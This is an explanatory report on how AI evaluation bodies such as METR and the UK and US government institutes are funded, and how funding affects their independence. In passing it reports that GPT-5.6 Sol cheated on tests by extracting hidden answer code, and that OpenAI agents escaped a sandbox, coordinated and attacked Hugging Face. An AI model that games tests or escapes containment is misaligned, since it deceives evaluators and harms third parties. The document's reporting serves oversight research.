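# How Third-Party AI Evaluation Bodies Are Funded, and What It Does to Their Expertise and Independence

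## What evaluation bodies do and who pays for them

Third-party AI evaluation bodies are outside organisations that test a company's AI models or review its claims about their safety. Some are government agencies, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Others are non-profits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures how much work AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. A few are for-profit firms. The companies that train the models, called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, which reports their tests and the risks they found and sometimes includes outside evaluators' results.

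Third-party AI evaluation is a young field. The UK AI Security Institute dates its team to November 2023 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, wrote in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations could yet do the work rigorously and securely. It also described what developers want from outside assessors. Assessors may check the developer's own tests, either by rerunning them or by reviewing the reasoning from results to conclusions. They may run tests of their own or try to break the model's safeguards. They may also provide skills that the developer's staff lack, which is closer to consultancy because the results are mainly for the developer's own use.

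Evaluation bodies can check a developer's claims without running new tests. In March 2026, METR published its review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR read an unredacted copy and judged whether the evidence supported Anthropic's case. Most of the costs of evaluation, though, come from testing models directly.

### How an evaluation runs

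Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test one before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. The few with early access mostly had "black-box" access, meaning they could send the model prompts and read its answers but could not see its inner workings.

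METR had somewhat more access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), a set-up guide for OpenAI's coding software, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Evaluators ask for versions without safeguards because they learn little from a refusal. A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still be able to give detailed information about it, and someone may later find a way past the refusal.

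The evaluator then decides what to measure and finds or writes the tasks. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the government institutes' ten-member network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to settle why they are running the evaluation, then define precisely the ability they want to measure. They should then check that a candidate test measures that ability, that its questions have not leaked into the model's training data, and that it is not "saturated", meaning that the best models all score too well for it to tell them apart. SecureBio guards against leaks by keeping some tasks entirely private and comparing a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest.

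METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR collects tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person, in some cases by paying people to do the task. The people it times have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A time horizon of two hours means a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take such a person two hours.

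A model can easily score below its ability on a test. Capability elicitation is the work of drawing out its full ability by rewording prompts, supplying tools, and adjusting the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and work through many steps. Changing the scaffold alone can change a score. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved its tests from Vivaria, which it had written itself, to Inspect, a free package from the UK institute. It compared five models on both, and two, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under Vivaria. The differences were small, but an evaluator with time for only one set-up would have missed them. An evaluator can also tune the set-up so closely to the test that the score no longer reflects the model's ability.

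Evaluators also have to judge whether a model did the task honestly. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR regarded none of these figures as robust. It based its most important conclusion, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research, partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it.

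The last step is the report, and the contract affects what it can include. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Both sides informally understood that this review was for checking confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. SecureBio publishes firmer rules. Developers can ask for confidential business information to be removed, but they cannot redact a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio states whether a redaction affects its conclusions.

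### What it costs

Skilled people are evaluators' scarcest resource. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few experts combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology or hacking, and Brundage and colleagues add that most governments struggle to build and keep this expertise. Evaluators also need skilled workers to attempt the tasks, which becomes expensive as the tasks get longer. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

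Computing used to be a small part of the cost of an evaluation. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), an academic project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs to test nine models once on nine tests of AI agents (models that act over many steps with tools). A single pass is weak evidence. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer-service test on which performance fell from 60% on one run to 25% when measured as consistency across eight. Eight passes over the whole leaderboard would cost about $320,000. Agent tests are also harder to shrink. Researchers have cut older question-and-answer tests to a hundredth of their size or less while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but have cut agent tests only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The Hugging Face article concludes that academics, government institutes and journalists now reach the limit of their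 budgets before the limit of their technique.

Evaluators with early access to models have to spend money on security because they hold things that others want to steal. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), each unreleased model gets an animal codename, only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's output, and they work in a secret copy of the code. Even so, METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to publicly available models through a researcher's badly protected web application. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice partly because the credits were free, so no bill or spending limit alerted it. It found no sign that the attackers had reached sensitive data. After this theft and a wave of attacks in May, it hired a security lead, bought more help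 from outside consultants and made plans for a full-time security engineer.

Evaluators have to keep updating their test suites because the tests become too easy as models improve. In its January 2026 update, METR revised 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the larger suite as "nearly saturated". An evaluator has to do this work between evaluations, when no client has ordered it, which is one reason the form of its funding matters as well as the amount.

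### Ways of paying

Standing core funding pays for an organisation's general running. It is promised for years or renewed by default, and is not tied to a single deliverable. The usual example is a government institute's regular budget, and a donor's multi-year gift for general purposes is similar. Bodies win competitive project funding against rival applicants, for a defined piece of work with an end date. Examples include government tenders and calls for proposals, such as the one on capability evaluations run by Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder.

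A client fee is a payment from a developer to the body that evaluates it. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment, takes no money for other assessments, and discloses which ones were paid for. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a common concern that because developers now choose and pay their own evaluators, an evaluator who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Working for free also has a drawback, because it subsidizes the company. To avoid this, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends and also does paid work for industry, aims to charge at least as much as consultants do.

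In-kind support is free or subsidised model use, computing or office space that a developer gives in place of money. It can be large, as the stolen credits show, and even METR, which is funded by donations and refuses developers' money, receives it. The legal form of support also affects how much control the evaluator has over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but free credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them.

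An evaluation company can raise money from investors by giving them a share of the company. This money can pay for staff and tools before there is any revenue, but the company must then find customers, and developers are obvious candidates. Evaluation bodies can also hold investments themselves. Epoch AI, for example, keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

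Under pooled funding, many developers pay into a common fund, and someone other than the evaluated company uses it to pay the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund of this kind, on the ground that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the work. The developer no longer picks the evaluator or pays it directly, though the fund still depends on developers' contributions.

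### Expertise, continuity and cooperation

How an evaluation body is paid can affect how well it does this work. Expertise is its ability to measure the strongest models correctly, which takes both people and equipment. Knowledge is of limited use without equipment. In a 2025 joint exercise of the government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing.

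Continuity is an evaluator's ability to repeat its evaluations on the next model, with staff who remember the last one and tasks that still work. Adan and colleagues treat it as a separate condition of independence, alongside freedom of judgement and the means to run tests. An evaluator that can publish whatever it likes this year may not have the computing power to run tests next year.

Evaluators can cooperate by sharing software, tasks and results. METR now runs its tests on the UK institute's Inspect, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June records that at least one government unit uses Hawk, a platform METR released for running evaluations at scale. Results are shared less. The Hugging Face article describes developers, academics, auditors and journalists each paying for overlapping runs, because earlier teams published a single score without the detailed output. Bodies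 that compete for the same contracts have a further reason to keep their tasks private, although some secrecy is necessary to keep the tests out of training data.

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations so far have not included access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the safeguards inside the company. An evaluator on good terms with a developer may get more access and candour, but it also has more to lose by publishing something unwelcome. Evaluators depend on developers for access even when no money changes hands. METR took no fee for evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI could still stop part of the report.

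### Who funds the evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is a first attempt to map this money across the whole field. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, developers had done 68% internally, which leaves at most about 166 done by anyone else.

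There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared in the system cards of several developers. Their money came from a small set of recurring charitable, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. Some evaluators received money from developers whose models they were helping to assess. This concentration threatens continuity even if every funder is well-meaning. If one large donor changes its priorities, several evaluators may lose income in the same year, and several developers may lose their outside testers.

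The 68% figure is for system cards, which developers write, and other sources give a different picture. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) found that outside evaluators covered matters such as bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously in their reporting than developers did. A count of citations is also a poor measure of effort, since a quick run of a public test and several weeks of expert probing can each be one entry.

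The map's main limit is that it contains only what evaluators and funders disclose. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, and that evaluation contracts are usually confidential. Payments from a developer to its own evaluator are probably among the facts both sides least want to publish, so the number of such cases in the map is best read as a minimum.

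## Government institutes with standing budgets: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Public budgets fund the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, so neither has to sell evaluations to developers or compete for next year's funding. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled them saying that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. That November he announced the institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The idea therefore came partly from a conversation with the people whose models the institute would test.

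The US government set up its own institute under President Biden, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops standards and methods of measurement. Like its UK counterpart, it was first called the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

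### Budgets and their legal basis

Until July 2026 the UK institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million in its research allocations for 2025/26. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) set aside £60 million a year for the following four years, or £240 million in total, to maintain the institute's current operations. This was a 9% cut followed by a freeze, while DSIT's overall research budget was set to grow faster than inflation. Since evaluations become more expensive as models take on longer tasks, the institute would also be able to do less testing each year with £60 million.

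The government changed course in October 2026, after security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. It promised the institute an additional £120 million, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. That equals half of the four-year plan.

The US centre gets about one-eighth as much as the UK institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million on the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) lists a slightly higher current budget for the centre, $11.0 million, and a request for $28.0 million in 2027. The requested amount would still be only about a third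 of the UK institute's planned budget.

| Financial year | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | Up to $10m from Congress; $11.0m by NIST's count |
| 2026/27 | £60m | $28.0m requested |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £60m a year | Congress decides year by year |
| Extra, announced October 2026 | £120m | None |

The UK financial year starts in April and the US one in October.

Both budgets are less secure than the table may suggest. The British Parliament votes on a department's spending totals each year and has no separate vote on the institute. In a memorandum to Parliament on its 2026/27 budget, DSIT (2026) warned that its allocations could change during the year as ministers redeployed money. The four-year plan was also only a guide, and DSIT reserved the right to move money away from work that did not deliver the expected results. The plan still lets the institute hire people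 and start long projects because it expects the money to come, although it has no legal claim to it.

In the US, the centre's $10 million comes from an explanatory statement that accompanies the annual spending law. Agencies normally follow these statements but have to wait for a new one every year. Disputes over the budget of NIST, which is more than a hundred times larger, can also affect the centre. For 2026, the Trump administration requested $831.9 million for the whole agency, a cut of about $628 million (NIST, 2025), but Congress gave it $1.85 billion. The 2027 request would more than double the centre's money while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. That may leave the centre worse off if it relies on colleagues in those laboratories.

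In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation doesn't provide the money, so Congress would still have to do that in a spending law each year.

### Staff and pay

By March 2026 the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). A budget of £60 million is less than £600,000 for each of them, and that has to cover salaries, computing, security, other employees and grants. The US centre is far smaller. ABC News called it "tiny" and reported that it had lost staff. The centre's budget limits testing as well as hiring. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests eight times would use about 3% of its annual budget.

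Developers hire from the same small pool of specialists as government institutes and can pay them partly in company shares, which governments cannot offer. Governments therefore look for ways around ordinary civil service hiring. A US Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would keep NIST's special authority to hire critical technical experts in place until 2035 and set security rules for temporary fellows from outside government (congress.wiki, 2026). In Britain, DSIT set up a team to recruit leading AI specialists into government.

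A government post can also offer the chance to test powerful models before release, which most jobs outside AI developers cannot. This probably helps recruitment, so an institute that loses access to these models may later lose staff too.

Both institutes lost senior people in 2026, but the US centre lost them much faster. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

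Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, gave up full-time work at the end of September for personal reasons. Leung had helped to set up the institute and build its research programme. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) described a planned handover in which Leung would stay on as vice-chair. The institute kept an adviser who knew its earlier work, whereas the US centre had three heads in about four months.

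### What steady money has bought

The UK institute's most widely used product is Inspect, free software for running evaluations, released in 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the questions or tasks. The solver controls how the model attempts them, including its instructions, tools and step limit. The scorer marks the result, for example by comparing it with a known answer or having another model judge it. Because these parts are separate, researchers can change the model and keep everything else the same, or test one model with several scaffolds to see how much the scaffold matters.

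Work like Inspect is hard to fund in other ways. A company that sells evaluations has little reason to give its software to competitors. A grant might pay for a first version, but usually not for the years of maintenance that users need. Evaluators who share one package, as METR and the institute now do, can also rerun each other's tests more easily. But they rely on the British government to maintain it, though the risk is limited because the code is public and someone else could take over.

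Steady funding also lets the institute repeat its measurements. DSIT says the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by March 2026. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

The AI Security Institute's repeated testing has shown that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are lagging less behind the best closed models at hacking. Through most of 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months, but two more recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. A single round of testing would have shown only the current lag. The trend matters to governments because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

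The two institutes also jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and the AI Security Institute published the results in November and December 2024. Joint tests let two teams with different skills examine the same model and check each other's findings. They are easier for institutes that don't compete for contracts, because neither loses a client by showing the other its methods.

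The UK institute also has an agreement with its Australian counterpart, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, and has worked on research with Google DeepMind. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that other countries asked to learn from the institute's work after it tested Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses. The institute has also made a donation to METR and more than £15 million in grants for outside research.

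The UK institute's achievements don't prove that standing funding works better than other kinds. Its budget is large as well as steady, and METR produced a widely used measure while funded by donations. The US centre is the more useful comparison, because it also has a regular budget but has produced much less public work.

### New names and new remits

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not include bias.

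The institute's technical work seems to have changed little after it was renamed. In March 2025, less than a month after the announcement, it published its approach to preventing misuse of AI and loss of control, meaning AI systems escaping human direction. In April it announced 20 grants for research on systemic safety. It also kept adding staff and continued its tests of chemistry, biology and hacking. Subjects outside security were at greater risk of losing funding, since an institute that defines its mission by security has less reason to support them.

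The US renaming went with a larger change of purpose. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name in June 2025 and presented the centre as a supporter of American innovation. According to the budget documents, NIST wanted the extra $17 million for 2027 to speed up AI innovation, the worldwide adoption of American AI and American dominance over foreign competitors. A damaging finding about an American model would work against the purpose of that money, although the centre can still test models well, and companies may adopt AI sooner if they trust its tests.

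The White House then took closer control of the centre. In April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the planned move. ABC News reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

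The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics feared that officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. They could both be right, but for now outsiders have much less information with which to judge the centre's work.

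The UK institute has also moved closer to its head of government. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, broke up DSIT and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, called the break-up a mistake because three departments would have to work out who did what.

The institute nevertheless got its extra £120 million three months later, and it has continued to publish. In November Burnham quoted a letter in which the institute warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and might not work for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter is good evidence that the institute can say alarming things in public, but weaker evidence that it is independent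 of ministers, because Burnham was already seeking an international agreement on AI and the warning supported his case. Publishing a finding that embarrassed the government would be stronger evidence of independence.

### Access by agreement

Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the UK institute would get statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a minister at DSIT, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The UK institute therefore relies on access agreements with the major developers.

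Those agreements did not guarantee access in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) described reports that the institute would not get new models from either company.

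Anthropic did not explain its decision to IT Pro. American policy is a likelier reason than the institute's recently published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, though Anthropic may have preferred not to invite more of them. In June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users. Anthropic reportedly gave Mythos 5.1 to similar American organisations, and British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift. A wish to avoid more such findings would also not explain why OpenAI might hold back its models. The institute had the money, staff and tests to evaluate the model, but no right to insist on doing so.

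The US centre also depends on voluntary cooperation. Under Biden, the leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it. In September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not explained how it will check compliance. The centre probably gets access more easily because it is in the developers' home country. The UK institute has more staff and publishes more, while the US centre is better placed to see new American models but has stopped publishing its findings.

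The two institutes can test a model together only if its developer is willing to give it to both, as one was in 2024. If a developer gives its next model only to American testers, British experts cannot help test it, and shared software such as Inspect does little to make up for that.

### The government's own interests

The UK government wants investment from AI companies as well as safe models. While DSIT was funding the institute, it set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to back British AI firms, and created "AI Growth Zones" to attract investment. For part of that time, Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When Leung stepped back, the AI minister praised Leung for building the institute and establishing the growth zones. The same person was therefore helping to examine the leading AI companies and to make Britain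 attractive to their industry. This need not have biased the institute's findings, and someone with both jobs may be better at getting ministers to act on test results.

The July 2026 reorganisation kept these interests in one department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the adoption of AI in public services and the institute. A department trying to get civil servants to use AI has a reason to want reassuring findings from the institute.

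OpenAI and Anthropic are also to give the government up to £200 million in model credits for its new biosecurity work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits are not for the institute, but they come from two companies whose models it tests, and their maximum value exceeds the extra £120 million that the institute received in the same package. Ministers who need those credits may be slower to press the companies over access.

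Personal careers can create a similar problem. Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee that reviews former ministers' jobs noted in the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made numerous decisions as prime minister that affected the AI sector. He no longer had power over the institute when he took the job, but the concern is that current ministers and officials might expect similar offers.

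In the US, OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may simply want competent testers in government, and a stronger centre would help the public too. But if developers become some of the centre's most effective supporters in Washington, its leaders will have a reason to keep them happy, even though no developer funds it.

### Does public money make an evaluator independent?

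The best argument for public funding is that publicly funded evaluators don't need repeat business. The UK institute could publish its findings on Mythos 5 without risking the loss of a fee from Anthropic, whereas a commercial evaluator might have hesitated. Public bodies also answer to elected representatives, whose questions a private evaluator could ignore.

That supervision works only if the representatives get answers. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute that it had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and had then proposed a date when members were away (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The committee needed the meeting for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The delay may have been just poor administration during a reorganisation. Congress had a more serious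 problem with the US centre, since it was asking why reports that used to be public had stopped.

Public money therefore addresses only one of the pressures on an evaluator, its financial dependence on the developer. The government that funds it instead may want the developer's investment, its credits or its success against foreign rivals, and the evaluator still depends on the developer for access. The British experience suggests that these pressures can be mild enough for an institute to build real expertise and publish unwelcome results about a company. The American experience shows that a change of political priorities can quickly undo much of that, even while the budget holds steady or grows.

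A law could help by giving an institute a fixed remit, a director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss, and a duty to publish. Each would address a weakness that appeared in 2026. The law would also need a separate provision on access to models. The Senate bill would establish a centre in law and have it develop testing standards and tools, but most of its activities would remain voluntary, so developers could still decline to take part.

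## METR, which lives on donations and refuses developers' money

METR is a private non-profit, so no government can rename it or change its remit. It also has no budget that renews by default, so it has to persuade donors to pay for its work. It will not take money from the companies whose models it tests.

### From a project inside a research centre to $71 million

Beth Barnes started the work that became METR after leaving OpenAI in the summer of 2022. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that Barnes wanted a neutral outside organisation to develop AI evaluations. Barnes had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety, hosted the project under the name ARC Evals.

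ARC Evals tested GPT-4 for OpenAI and Claude for Anthropic on terms that left it little independence. The companies provided computing credits. Non-disclosure agreements covered all the work, and the testers had no right to tell outsiders what they found. They could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular purpose) and never had access to the version OpenAI released. METR later described the tests as "informal pilots" and told readers not to regard them as audits.

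The group became a separate non-profit in December 2023, took the name METR, and had 20 employees a few months later. Its first large grant came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a scheme run from TED, the conference organisation, in which donors such as MacKenzie Scott and the Gates Foundation jointly fund ambitious projects. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the scheme raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities, and about $17 million of that was for METR.

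METR's tax return for 2024, which ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* summarises, lists $13.6 million in contributions, or 99.7% of its revenue. The rest was investment income, and none came from selling services. METR spent $8.2 million that year, about half of it on pay, and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at the same rate of spending.

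METR was therefore still looking for money in late 2025. Its three main lines of work were measuring what models can do, assessing risk across the industry, and studying how well automated monitors catch misbehaving AI. In its report to donors that November, METR said each could make good use of about $5 million in 2026.

It raised far more than that. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. That is more than eight times what METR spent in 2024. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled the figure to give "annualized" commitments of $142 million, which is misleading because METR may not raise as much in the next six months.

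METR has many sources of funding. On its website it thanks individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK AI Security Institute, and pooled donor funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. If one of these donors lost interest, METR could probably carry on, unlike an institute funded by a single government. But many of them give because they worry about AI, so a change in opinion among such donors could reduce several donations at once.

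### What METR will and won't accept

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models.

In an earlier appeal for donations, METR was open to gifts from developers' employees, provided that senior decision-makers did not give and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It could therefore have taken nearly half its budget from people whose savings depended on the companies it tested. The newer rule bars these gifts, and METR is giving up a growing amount of money as a result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) called Anthropic's recent share sale a "blockbuster IPO". Some Anthropic employees are now rich and care about AI safety, but METR has to turn their gifts away.

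The wording leaves a gap, though. An employee could give to a pooled fund whose managers choose the recipients, and those managers could pass some of the money to METR without the employee having directed it there. METR could close the gap by asking pooled funds where their money comes from.

Free model use is the largest exception to METR's refusal of developers' support. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell model use. METR uses them for evaluations, but also for general research and engineering. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, described developers as providing the tokens "in exchange for helping to test their models", which makes them sound somewhat like a fee.

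The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the main thing developers sell, so METR is not financially independent if it accepts millions of dollars' worth of them, even if it would never resell them. This is partly right. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, so nobody would lose their job if a developer cut them off, but METR's research would cost more. With $71 million in commitments, METR could now afford to pay for at least some of its use of public models, which would weaken the objection. It can't buy access to unreleased models, because developers don't sell it.

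METR reduces the remaining conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Under its policy, staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This is a sensible test, but METR's own staff decide what the outsider would think. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, and METR can afford one.

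### What the donations paid for

METR's *Why donate?* describes gifts made through its donation page as unrestricted, so METR can spend them on whatever it thinks most useful. The Audacious Project's grant was for developing and using tests for dangerous abilities, a broader purpose than most grants have. Both kinds of money suit work that takes years or that nobody has ordered.

The time horizon measurements are the best example. They are valuable because they test successive models, including those from rival developers, on comparable tasks. METR found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results. GPT-3.5 could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes at the end of 2024, GPT-5 reached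 three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. A developer might pay to have its own models tested, but it has little reason to pay for tests of other developers' models.

The chart has become very influential. According to the New York Times profile, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study it closely, and OpenAI and Anthropic try to beat each other's scores. Developers therefore benefit from METR's tests when the results are good, which gives METR some bargaining power. But it also gives a generous measurement commercial value to a developer, even one that pays no fee. METR's staff have cautioned against reading too much into single results. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

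METR has had to keep rebuilding the measurement. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgement. Models did worse than people at one of the open-ended tasks, scoring philosophical arguments, but they kept improving exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

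Donations also let METR admit that one of its methods had stopped working. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks, and found that AI tools slowed the developers down, although they thought the tools were helping. It then began a larger trial with about 40 people, but by February 2026 it had concluded that the new results were unreliable. Some people refused to take part, or held back tasks on which they expected AI to save them time, so the trial probably understated the benefit of the newer tools. METR published this and started looking for other methods, which would have been more awkward if a contract had required it to deliver a figure by a certain date.

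METR could also respond to events it had not planned for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment, found a way to communicate with one another and attacked Hugging Face, the AI platform, over several days. METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Business Standard described the investigation as a study of how the agents behaved during the attack, which hundreds of them joined. Since METR takes no money from AI companies, it did the work without a fee from OpenAI, and no one could have applied for a grant for it in advance. METR's president, Chris Painter, later submitted testimony on the incident to the US Senate.

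### Money but not enough people

In its earlier appeal, METR said it needed to pay large salaries because developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so it has to hire people who might otherwise work for those developers. At the time, its recruiting was "to some degree, constrained by our fundraising".

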